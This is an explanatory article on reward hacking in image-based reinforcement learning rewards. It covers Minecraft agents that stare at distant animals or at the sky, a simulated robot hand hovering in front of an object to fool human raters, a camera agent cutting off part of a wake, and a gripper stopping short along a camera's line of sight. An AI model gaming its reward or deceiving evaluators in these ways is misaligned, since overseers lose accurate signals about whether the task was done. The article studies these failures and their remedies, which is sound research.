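# Reward hacking in image-based reward models for reinforcement learning

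## How images become rewards, and what counts as exploiting them

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. Its policy, today usually a neural network, maps observations to probabilities over actions. One run from start to end is an episode, and the policy's behaviour during it is a rollout. Each step also yields a number called the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, so the quantity to maximise is J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where π is the policy and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

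*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. It also points out how such schemes fail, since a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may put things under the table. Reward hacking is raising the computed reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, or that harm it. The true reward measures whether the robot really did the task.

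In a simulator, the true reward is easy to get because the program already stores where each object is, such as a mug. No such record exists outside a simulator. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier robotics projects used instead: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door had opened. Each new task needs its own instruments, whereas an ordinary camera is cheap and often already on the robot.

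The other obstacle is writing the reward by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that users understand what they want only implicitly, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. Most people can tell from a photograph whether a book is on a shelf, but few could write a program that decides this from pixels. Researchers therefore train a model to judge.

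### From the scene to the policy update

An image-based reward is computed from one or more images of a scene instead of from the scene's true state. A camera first photographs the scene. Software may then shrink or crop the image, mask out everything except one object, or pick a few frames from a video. A reward model, usually a learned one, turns the result into a raw score. Some systems then normalise that score against a reference, such as the largest size the object could reach in the frame. The learning algorithm uses the final score to update the policy.

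*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical chain of this kind to train policies for a robot arm. One of its reward models, Robometer, receives eight frames of a rollout and returns the probability that the last frame shows success. The paper determines what the arm actually did from the simulator's joint positions and contacts, which the reward models never receive.

The update step matters more for hacking than it might seem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a common version, written for language models but with the same arithmetic. The algorithm draws a group of attempts from the current policy, scores each one, and computes an advantage

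Â = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. A failed attempt therefore gains ground whenever it scores above the group's average, however low its score is in absolute terms.

Many systems add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for behaving differently from the initial policy π₀. The optimal policy under this penalty gives each rollout τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β), where r(τ) is the rollout's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rollouts that π₀ never produces therefore still have zero probability, but rare ones can become much more likely if their reward is high.

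### Five kinds of image-based reward

The oldest idea is to photograph the finished task and reward the agent according to how close its current image is to that photograph: r = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, where o is the current image, g is the goal image, and φ is an encoder that turns an image into a vector. Without an encoder, the formula compares raw pixels. Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) instead learns a representation in which distance to the goal image can serve as a reward for robot tasks. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) uses the last frames of successful demonstrations as goals and encodes them with the robot policy's own visual network.

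For tasks like "go to the chair", a designer can use the target's apparent size as the reward, measured as the share of the image it covers. The reward is then r = (1/N) Σ mᵢ, where N is the number of pixels and mᵢ is 1 if pixel i belongs to the target and 0 otherwise. A segmentation model supplies the mask of mᵢ values.

A success classifier is a network that outputs the probability that an image shows the finished task. The usual reward is the logarithm of that probability, r = log p(success | o), where o is the image. Singh and colleagues prefer this form partly because log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent nears the goal, which gives the policy a learning signal before its first success.

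Text can replace the goal photograph. CLIP is a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together, and it maps both to vectors in one space. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, r = f(o)·h(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖h(l)‖), where f encodes the image o and h encodes the instruction l. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that short prompts were enough to learn most of the tasks tested, that larger CLIP models gave much better rewards, and that a correction called goal-baseline regularization brought the scores closer to the true reward.

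Newer systems ask a VLM to grade the attempt directly. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) found that no existing VLM did well across all their robot tasks, so they trained their own graders, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in *RoboReward*. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, rewards from the larger model worked better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as those given by people. Luo and colleagues take the expected value of the model's grade k, which runs from 1 to 5, and map it to the interval from 0 to 1. If the map is linear, the reward is r = (E[k] − 1)/4. Other graders estimate progress frame by frame. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), Robometer learned from such progress labels and from preferences between whole attempts.

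*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies multimodal language models that earn reward for text answers about images. This is a different problem because the text is scored and the image is an input.

### A definition, and how little it lets through

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and a stand-in, or proxy, and write J₁ and J₂ for the values they assign to a policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

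J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the result under one reward and worsens it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their cleaning robot example shows how sensitive the condition is. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because, although it sometimes gives equal reward to outcomes that differ in true reward, it never reverses their order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

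Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly sets with some volume, such as the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state). On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards either ranks all policies identically or includes a reward that gives every policy the same value. This follows from the linearity of a policy's value, J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a), where F(s,a) is the discounted count of how often the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these counts along which value increases. If two rewards have different directions and the policy can vary freely, some small change to the policy raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The theorem also applies to the set of policies with nearly the best proxy score, because that set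 has volume too.

When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line, which the original proof used without stating. Along a line, every non-constant reward either rises or falls throughout, so any two such rewards agree on every comparison or on none.

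The main theorem does not strictly cover policies computed by a network that reads camera images. Such a network has far fewer weights than there are possible images, so the policies it can express need not fill any volume in policy space. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite policy sets without volume allow unhackable proxies and others do not. They also stress that a hackable pair of rewards does not guarantee hacking, since training may never find the policies that exploit the proxy. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that any image-based reward has policies that exploit it, and to ask which of them training will reach.

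Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the older definition too restrictive and define hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. Hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes silly cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign flipped, and sets a threshold that an experimenter can measure.

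The threshold is arguably too lenient for image-based rewards. Luo and colleagues trained a policy to open a particular drawer, and it got better at that but also opened a wrong drawer more often. If task success is the true reward, this was not hacking by that threshold, because the policy ended above its starting point, even though part of the rise in score came from failures. It was hacking under the looser definition, which is raising the score in ways that do not serve the task.

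### Noise and tampering

A reward can be bad without being hacked, as when a checker that labels attempts as successes or failures errs at random. Rad and colleagues show that learning in this case depends on the rate at which the checker passes correct attempts minus the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. If the difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning. The policy drifts if the difference is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In their experiments, a language model wrote Python programs under artificial noise, and its performance went from improving to worsening when the difference fell below zero, as predicted.

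That reassurance depends on treating all failures alike. A classifier might pass 90% of successes, 5% of ordinary failures and 95% of one odd failure in which the gripper hides the object. If the initial policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts and produces the odd failure in 2%, the classifier passes only about 7% of failures overall, and the difference between the pass rates for successes and failures is a large 0.83. Yet the odd failure earns more on average than success does, so a policy trained hard enough on the score alone will come to prefer it. Random errors average out over many attempts, but a policy can learn to produce an error that recurs whenever the same picture does.

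Published work does not always distinguish the two. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "noise" for any wrong reward from a VLM, and finds that false positives, failed attempts scored as successes, do more damage than missed successes. Some of the behavior it describes is hacking by the definitions above. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents settled on the easiest movements that brought reward, such as heading in one direction, and skipped the harder, well-timed actions.

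Tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent alters the reward program or the feedback that trains it. In the second, the agent alters the program's inputs. In their toy world, for example, an agent rewarded for diamonds can add fake ones to its own view.

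Writers disagree about how to classify interference with the reward model's observations. Leike and colleagues count it as tampering, as opposed to "gaming" a flawed reward. Everitt and colleagues call it both tampering and a kind of gaming, while Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) puts camera-angle tricks in the same class as rewritten software tests.

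A useful way to classify exploits is by what would fix them. A robot that holds a picture in front of the camera is hacking an image-based reward, because the code and hardware work as built and a different view or a better reward model might catch the trick. If an agent overwrites the stored score, the fix is better computer security, because no improvement in the handling of images would help.

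### Why pictures invite exploits

A camera c turns a scene s into an image c(s), and a reward model g gives that image the reward g(c(s)). Two scenes that produce the same image get the same reward whatever g is, so training g on more data or making it larger cannot help it distinguish them. A small object near the lens can cover the same pixels as a large one far away, and a robot hand between the camera and an object can appear to grasp it. Scenes with different images can also get the same reward, because cropping, shrinking and encoding discard detail. Wang and colleagues describe reward models in general as lossy compression that gives many behaviours the same score, which lets the policy drift towards the easiest.

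Showing a reward model more than the final image can help, because two scenes that look alike at the end of an episode may have looked different earlier. Everitt and colleagues argue that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward based on the full history of actions and observations can rule out input tampering. But their construction rewards the agent only for following that policy, and anyone who could write such a reward could write the policy directly.

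The policy also influences which images the reward model receives. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a classifier used as a reward receives images from a policy that is being trained to score highly. Singh and colleagues note that the policy can reach images unlike any in the classifier's training set, where the classifier's output may be wrong. They say that ruling this out in advance would require negative examples covering the whole range of possible states.

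If the policy steers by the same camera that feeds the reward model, it has a reason not to blind that camera, because it would lose information it needs for the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward use different observations. For example, a robot might steer by a camera on its wrist while the reward model scores images from a second camera on a tripod.

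Leike and colleagues observe that an agent, unlike a researcher who designs adversarial images, cannot feed arbitrary pixels to the reward model. It has to produce the misleading image through its actions in its environment. An image generator trained on an image score does not have this restriction, because its action is the image itself.

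## Making the target larger in the frame

A target looks larger as a camera gets closer to it, which makes apparent size a convenient reward for tasks such as "go to the cow". Suppose a target with area S faces a camera at distance z, and the camera's focal length is f pixels. The target's image then covers f²S/z² pixels, and in a frame of N pixels its apparent size is

A = f²S / (N z²).

Halving the distance between the camera and the target doubles the target's width and height in the frame, so its area quadruples. A cow that covers 1% of the frame at 8 m covers 4% at 4 m and 16% at 2 m.

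This also means the reward changes very little while the target is far away. Walking from 8 m to 7 m adds 0.3 percentage points to the cow's share of the frame, while walking from 3 m to 2 m adds almost 9. A few mislabelled pixels can hide the gain from a step taken far from the cow.

### When size measures progress

In the formula, only z measures how close the agent is to the target. If the lens is fixed and there is a single target with constant S, A rises exactly when z falls. Ranking images from largest to smallest apparent size then also ranks them from nearest to farthest, so size is a fair proxy for progress, at least until the target overflows the frame.

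An agent with a zoom lens can raise the focal length f instead, since doubling f enlarges the target as much as halving the distance does. An agent that can choose among targets can pick one with a larger S, such as a cow instead of a calf. A cow also has a larger S from the side than from the front. If the mask marks every cow, the reward adds up the areas of all the cows in view, so the agent can earn more by viewing a herd than by standing near one animal.

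Zooming in is a loophole only if the task is to get closer. In *Eagle*, Sandha, Balaji and colleagues (2023) trained pan-tilt-zoom cameras, which turn and zoom from a fixed position, to follow vehicles. The goal there is a large picture of the vehicle. But when the researchers put several vehicles in view, the policy followed the larger one nearer the centre of the image and stayed with it, which would be a fault if the operator wanted a different one.

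In a simulator, a designer can avoid these problems by using the actual distance to the target. *RL-GPT* (2024) does this in the video game Minecraft, where simulated lidar measures the distance. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) also uses Minecraft but relies on apparent size, because many other environments do not provide the distance.

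### Staring and sky-gazing in Minecraft

Minecraft players gather materials, hunt and build in a world made of blocks. MineCLIP is a version of CLIP that the MineDojo project adapted to the game using YouTube videos. It compares the last 16 frames of play with a text such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword", and the reward depends on how well that text matches the frames compared with competing prompts.

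Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the named animal is in view. An agent that has spotted a distant cow therefore gains little by walking towards it, and earns the reward at every step even while standing still. Jiang and Lu report that agents trained on this reward tend to stare at the target from a distance. In an episode where an agent approaches a cow to milk it, their own size-based reward rises across the three moments they compare, while MineCLIP's reward varies with no relation to the distance.

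Staring hurts performance most in hunting tasks. A cow, sheep or pig takes at least two hits to kill and runs away after the first, so the agent has to chase it. If the MineCLIP reward is already high at long range, only the bonus for the kill encourages the agent to chase, and an agent that keeps its distance almost never receives that bonus.

An agent can learn to stare at the target even without an image recognition error. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trains robots to find positions from which they can inspect an object. Part of the reward is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the target. This term uses true positions instead of images, and it does not depend on distance. The agent exploited it by standing still and facing the target. In both cases, the reward for looking at the target does not grow as the agent gets closer.

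Jiang and colleagues found that an agent trained with the official MineCLIP on the task "hunt a chicken" kept looking at the sky. They infer that images of the sky scored highly, and they blame MineCLIP's training data, in which the narration often does not match the picture. When they retrained MineCLIP on 640,000 cleaned video clips, the success rate in this task rose from 0% to 15.3%. Better data can fix errors in which the model connects a text with the wrong picture. Staring at a cow needs a different remedy, because the model is correct that a cow is in view.

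### Training the score to follow size

Jiang and colleagues built that remedy into the training of a new model, CLIP4MC. Like CLIP, the model is trained to raise the similarity between a video clip and its own transcript and to lower the similarity between mismatched clips and transcripts. This training does not by itself make a nearby cow score higher than a distant one. The researchers first tried giving less weight to matching pairs in which the target was small. This did not work because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from the rest.

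They then deliberately spoiled some of the matching pairs. In each training batch, they replaced the correct clip with a random wrong one with probability

P_swap = P_max · max(0, 1 − a/τ),

where a is the share of the frame inside a box around the target, P_max is 0.5 and τ is 0.02. If the cow from the earlier example fills its box, the probability is 44% at 16 m, 25% at 8 m and zero within about 5.7 m, where the cow covers at least 2% of the frame. The model becomes less confident about clips with small targets, so its score rises as the target grows. The limit of 0.5 keeps the swaps from destroying what the model knows about which texts and videos match.

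The researchers collected 5,000 steps of cow hunting and compared each model's reward with the cow's apparent size, on a scale that emphasises small sizes. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for MineCLIP retrained on the cleaned clips and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. They estimated the cow's size with the same method they had used for the training data, so these correlations show that the training worked as intended but don't measure how well size indicates distance.

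The hunting results are the better test. Agents trained on each reward for a million steps had these success rates, averaged over four runs, with standard errors:

| Task | Official MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% ± 11.1 | 17.3% ± 10.6 | 39.8% ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% ± 16.7 | 33.0% ± 18.1 | 45.9% ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% ± 0.6 | 14.1% ± 10.6 | 30.6% ± 8.4 |
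| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 15.3% ± 10.6 | 26.1% ± 3.5 |

CLIP4MC was trained on the cleaned clips too, so the swaps explain only the difference between the last two columns. With four runs and errors this large, no single row is conclusive, but the difference is in the same direction in all four rows. Results on tasks without a chase also fit the explanation. All three rewards led to a success rate of about 84% in milking a cow, which stays put, and CLIP4MC's advantage was small against spiders, which approach the agent to attack it.

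The cleaning also favoured clips in which the target was large. Without that filter, the retrained MineCLIP was slightly better at finding the right text for a video but worse as a reward for hunting cows. Halfway through training, agents succeeded 0.7% of the time without the filter and 15.6% with it. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with success rates of 12.1% without the filter and 17.3% with it.

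Size cannot guide an agent when there is no target to measure. Jiang and colleagues expected no benefit from the swaps for "dig a hole", because no hole exists until the agent has made one. However, Jiang and Lu later trained a policy on a size-based reward with "hole" as the target, and it dug deeper as training went on. Perhaps the reward began to help once the agent had removed a few blocks by chance.

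### A mask weighted towards the centre

Jiang and Lu's method, COPL, measures the target's size directly. They changed MineCLIP so that it labels each small patch of the image instead of scoring the whole. A patch counts as part of the target if the target's name fits it better than any word on a list of common Minecraft objects, and if the model gives the target a probability above 0.2. The result is a mask m with H rows and W columns, in which each entry is 0 or 1. The reward, which they call the focal reward, is

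r = (1/HW) Σ mᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ, with kᵢⱼ = exp(−(i − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) − (j − μ₂)²/(2σ₂²)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the coordinates of the centre, σ₁ = H/3 and σ₂ = W/3. The weights k are the only difference from the plain area reward. They make target pixels count fully at the centre of the frame, about a third as much at the middle of the left or right edge, and about a tenth as much in a corner. The weights favour the centre partly because a player in this game can only hit an animal under the crosshair, which is in the middle of the screen. They are also meant to make the agent concentrate on one animal when there are several.

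In episodes of at most 200 steps, agents trained on the focal reward and a bonus for the kill succeeded in 71.3% of cow hunts, 68.8% of sheep hunts, 58.3% of pig hunts and 29.5% of chicken hunts. A chicken dies after a single hit, but its small body is hard to aim at. When MineCLIP's reward replaced the focal reward, the success rate was at most 5.3% on any task, and with the bonus alone it was at most 2.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CLIP4MC, because Jiang and colleagues allowed 500 steps per episode.

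### Why two cows can be worse than one

A plain area reward can discourage the agent from approaching a target when several are in view. Suppose two cows stand 8 m away, one near the left edge of the view and one near the right. Each covers 1% of the frame, so the reward is 2%. A single cow at 6 m would cover only 1.8%, so the agent gets a higher reward by keeping both cows in view at 8 m than by moving 2 m closer to one of them.

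To hunt, the agent has to turn towards one cow, which takes the other out of the frame. The reward immediately drops to 1%, then rises as the agent approaches, returning to 2% when the agent is 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 m away. With n cows at distance d, the reward returns to its starting value at a distance of d/√n, so with four cows the agent would have to cover half the distance to recover the lost reward.

A close-up still earns far more reward in the end, because one cow at 2 m covers 16% of the frame. The best policy under a plain area reward may well be to approach. But the first small changes toward approaching lower the reward, so training that improves the policy in small steps may settle on keeping both cows in view.

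Centre weighting reduces the fall in reward. If each cow is 40% of the frame's width from the centre, its weight is about 0.49, so the two together count for slightly less than one cow in the middle. Turning towards either of them now raises the reward immediately. The remedy is only partial, because two cows that are each 25% of the width from the centre have weights of about 0.75 and together count for 1.5 central cows. Once the second cow has left the frame, the agent has to come within 6.5 m of the first to regain the reward it had with both in view.

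Jiang and Lu tested this by doubling the number of animals, so there were always two of the target species, and spreading them over a wider area. Agents succeeded in 67.0% of cow hunts and 82.3% of sheep hunts with centre weighting, compared with 14.5% and 59.8% without it. The spread across the four cow runs without weighting was 21.8 points, larger than their average, so at least one run must have done much better than the others. This would make sense if the plain reward makes the chase hard to discover but still worthwhile once an agent discovers it.

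Aiming may also explain part of the gap. Without the weights, the agent is no longer rewarded for keeping the animal under the crosshair, which would matter even in a scene with one cow. Jiang and Lu report the unweighted reward only for scenes with two target animals, so their experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Small wakes and cut-off wakes

In *Autonomous Particle Image Velocimetry Using Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Rajani, Marsden and colleagues (2026) report two further exploits by an agent they trained to film flowing water with a robot arm. Particle image velocimetry measures a flow by photographing tiny particles that drift with it. A lamp lights a thin slice of the water, and software computes the velocity from how far the particles move between two images. Here, a wing-shaped body called a hydrofoil sits in a water tunnel and leaves a wake of slower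 water behind it. The agent positions the camera, which always points straight at the lit slice from 25 to 60 cm away. The camera should be close enough to record fine detail but far enough away to keep the whole wake in view.

The reward combines two quantities, capture c and fill φ:

c = |R ∩ V| / |R| and φ = |R ∩ V| / |V|,

where R is the region of the wake, V is the part of the slice that the camera sees, and the bars denote area. Capture is the share of the wake that is in view. Fill is the wake's apparent size. As long as the whole wake is visible, fill falls with the square of the camera's distance.

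For every wake there is a best camera position, the closest one from which the whole wake fits in the frame. If c* and φ* are the capture and fill at that position, the reward is

r = clip((c − 0.6)/(c* − 0.6), 0, 1) · min(φ/φ*, 1),

where clip(x, 0, 1) keeps x between 0 and 1. The reward equals 1 at the best position, however large the wake is, and it is zero if 60% of the wake or less is in view.

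Both corrections to the fill were necessary. When the researchers did not divide by φ*, the agent preferred small wakes, which gave a higher fill for equally good framing. They report this in one sentence, without figures. Each simulated scene contains only one hydrofoil at a time, so the preference presumably means that training favoured camera positions suited to small wakes, not that the agent passed over large wakes to look for smaller ones.

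When they removed the cap at 1, the agent moved closer than the best position and cut off part of the wake to raise the fill. The capture factor can fail to prevent this when a wake has a thin tail. Suppose the last tenth of a long wake's length contains only 2% of its area, and that c* is 1. Moving the camera 10% closer cuts off the tail. Capture falls to 0.98, which lowers the capture factor to 0.95. The camera sees 81% of its former area, so the fill rises to 0.98/0.81 = 1.21 times φ*. The reward is 0.95 with the cap, but 0.95 × 1.21 = 1.15 without it, which is more than the agent gets for framing the wake properly.

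The reward used the exact flow from the simulation, so neither exploit came from a mistake in recognising the wake. If the reward had been computed from the camera's images, filming the hydrofoil's shadow could also have earned a high fill. The shadow has no lit particles to follow, so the software reports slow water there, much like a wake, and these false wakes can be larger than the real one.

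The trained policy worked in a real water tunnel without further training. It framed the whole wake in 41 of 42 views, including those where the researchers moved the hydrofoil partway through. A fixed wide view contained the whole wake in only 7 of 11 settings. Measurements of how much the wake slows the water, checked against a detailed scan of the tunnel, also had about half as much error with the policy's views as with the fixed view. The drawback of this reward is that φ* depends on the true outline of the wake, which the researchers knew only in simulation. Training on real images would require estimating the largest achievable size.

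### Other ways to limit size

A designer who knows how large the target should appear can reward that size directly. Lorimer, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Dolly-In Filming Using a Ground-Based Robot*, trained a wheeled robot to film a dolly-in shot, in which the camera moves towards its subject until the subject fills a chosen part of the frame. The error is the difference between the actual and desired areas. They divide it by the desired area if the subject is too small, and by the gap between the desired area and a maximum area if it is too large. For a desired share of 20% and a maximum of 60%, a subject that covers 10% of the frame is as far off as one that covers 40%. Unlike a cap, which only stops rewarding extra size, this kind of error penalises the robot for coming too close.

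Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, use a fixed cap. Their robot arm searches shelves and cabinets for a toy with a camera on its wrist, and then hands over to another policy that grasps the toy. The size term is

r_area = clip(mask area, 1,000, 50,000) / 50,000,

with the area in pixels. Beyond 50,000 pixels, a closer view earns nothing more. The limit is the same for every object, so it would suit a small toy and a large box differently, while φ* adapts to each wake.

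The cap probably mattered little in this system, because the size term has a weight of only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a term that rewards keeping the toy near a chosen spot in the image and 10 for an overlap bonus. The robot earns the bonus when the mask and a 128 × 128 pixel square around that spot overlap by more than 10% of their combined area. A mask larger than about 164,000 pixels can't meet this condition even if it covers the whole square, so the bonus discourages extreme close-ups far more strongly than the cap does.

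Hu and colleagues did not test the reward without the cap. Their search policies also learned entirely from recorded demonstrations, so they could not discover exploits by trial and error during training. The recordings do show errors by the object detector, which no cap can fix. In one task with a toy duck, 69% of the demonstrations received a high reward suspiciously early, usually because the detector had labelled something wrongly. In a similar task with a toy pineapple, the figure was 3%.

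Sandha and colleagues' reward for pan-tilt-zoom cameras does not cap the target's size in the frame. It multiplies a centring score by the share of the frame filled by a box around the target and by a clipping factor, which is 1 if the whole target is in view and 0.3 if the box touches the edge of the image. The agent also receives a small penalty for each camera movement and a reward of −10 whenever the target is out of view.

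Whether a factor of 0.3 is low enough depends on the target's shape. In the square images the cameras produce, a car whose box is twice as wide as it is tall can cover up to 50% of the frame before it touches the edge, so zooming in until it fills the frame lowers the product of size and clipping factor from 0.5 to 0.3. A box four times as tall as it is wide, such as one around a lamp post or a thin standing figure, can cover only 25%. Zooming in until the target fills the frame would then raise the product from 0.25 to 0.3, and the agent would do better by cutting the target off. The policies in the experiments did not zoom in that far. Their boxes covered about 30% of the frame on average, and those trained in more varied scenes kept the vehicle slightly smaller, which Sandha and colleagues think helped them avoid losing it.

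## Viewpoint, depth and hiding things from the camera

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, and what it loses is depth. Put the origin at the lens, with X pointing right, Y up and Z straight ahead. A point at (X, Y, Z) then lands in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, and u and v are distances from the centre of the image. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves u and v unchanged. Every point on a line of sight therefore lands on the same pixel, and the image shows only the nearest one.

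This makes it hard to judge from a picture whether a robot's hand is touching an object. Suppose f is 500 pixels and a small cube sits 1 m away in the centre of the view. A hand 5 cm to the side of the cube appears 25 pixels away from it, but a hand 5 cm in front of the cube appears in the same place as the cube. The hand in front looks about 5% larger than it would at the cube's distance, but a gripper 4 cm wide would then span only 21 pixels instead of 20, and shrinking the image can erase the difference.

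*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan et al., 2026) gives the example of a cube resting on another cube, which can look much like a cube standing behind it. Shadows and familiar sizes give some clues to depth, and overlap shows which of two objects is nearer, but not by how much. Such clues may be enough for walking up to a cow, but a grasp can fail if it is off by a centimetre.

### The hand in front of the object

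The best-known exploit of this kind fooled people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model r̂ to these choices, assuming that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

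P = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The policy learned to maximise r̂ while people went on comparing new clips.

The paper's companion blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead held its hand between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp on camera. Dharna and colleagues attribute the mistake to the raters' single viewpoint.

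If people can't tell a hovering hand from a grasp, they choose each about half the time, and the formula fits their choices best when both get the same total reward. Hovering takes much less skill, so the policy is likely to find it first, and it then gains nothing by learning to grasp.

Two of the method's safeguards against other errors do not help here. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for careless mistakes but not for an illusion that all the raters share. They also kept collecting comparisons during training, which reveals where the reward model departs from human judgement, but here the model could match the raters' judgements perfectly and still be wrong. Even a reward model that received the hand's exact position would learn to reward hovering, because its training labels came from people who had seen only the video.

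OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could estimate depth. The post says that this dealt with this particular problem but gives no success rates. Human raters can use such lines without training, but a learned reward model would also have to be able to interpret them.

### Stopping short along the line of sight

In a 2025 course project, three Stanford students looked for the same exploit with a VLM in place of the human raters. In their task, FetchReach, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a red target. Gemma-3 27B, an open VLM from Google, received an image of the scene and output a number as the reward.

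The students first compared these scores with how close the gripper actually was to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the two differed only in sideways or vertical position as seen by the camera, −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight, and 0.1 when their positions were random.

They then trained a policy on the scores, which took about 35 hours, and tested it on 100 random target positions. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The camera viewed the scene at 45 degrees, so an error along its line of sight produces matching errors in the two horizontal coordinates. These errors had a correlation of 0.90. Only 7% of episodes ended within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success.

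A policy can end up like this without seeking out the line of sight. The scores rose as it got onto the line, but did not consistently rise as it moved along the line to the target. But depth may not explain every failure. The students report a standard deviation of 0.08 units for the corridor. If that describes its width, many of the final positions were also too far to the side to count as successes.

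To fix this, the students rendered half of their parallel simulations from the side and half from the front. They call this randomising the camera, although they used only two views. Success rose to 41%, 95% of episodes ended within 0.12 units of the target, and the corridor disappeared.

This is a course project on one task, and the students say that long training times limited the number of runs. The write-up also gives the original success rate as 7% in its results but 0% in its discussion. The rise to 41% is large either way, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern of final positions is stronger evidence because it matches the direction in which the scores had already failed.

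### What a second camera adds

Put the target at the origin, with x and y horizontal and z vertical. A front camera looks along the y axis and a side camera along the x axis, both from far enough away to ignore perspective. The front camera shows errors in x and z, and the side camera shows errors in y and z. Suppose each view's reward is minus the squared error that it shows:

r_front = −(x² + z²), r_side = −(y² + z²).

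A gripper 20 cm in front of the target, at (0, 20, 0) in centimetres, gets the maximum reward of 0 from the front camera but −400 from the side camera, so its average is −200. If only the front camera is used, every point along its line of sight to the target gets the maximum reward. Adding the side camera limits the maximum to the target itself, where the two lines of sight cross.

The cameras need to view the scene from clearly different directions. If their lines of sight differ by an angle θ, an error of length d along one camera's line of sight appears as d·sin θ in the other camera's view. The 20 cm error above would appear at its full length if the angle were 90 degrees, but as only 3.5 cm if it were 10 degrees.

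The students gave each simulation only one camera, so each score still left out one direction. The remedy could work because a single policy learned from both halves of the simulations, which amounts to training on the average of the two rewards. But this holds only if the policy can't tell which camera is scoring it. A policy that steers by the scoring camera's images could learn to stop short along that camera's line of sight. Scoring every rollout from both the front and the side would prevent this.

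Adding cameras does not correct errors that occur from every angle. A reward model may mistake a gripper beside a handle for one that is holding it, whether the image is taken from the front or the side. A firm grip and a loose one can look the same in all views. If a camera's view of the target is blocked, any estimate based on its image is only a guess.

### Averages, blocked views and joint scoring

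Because of that last problem, using several cameras can be worse than using one. Tu and colleagues scored 30 rollouts of a cube-picking task with Robometer, the robot reward model that estimates progress. The best single camera gave a correlation of 0.788. Averaging its scores with those of the worst camera lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view did not always help. On a peg-insertion task, it gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

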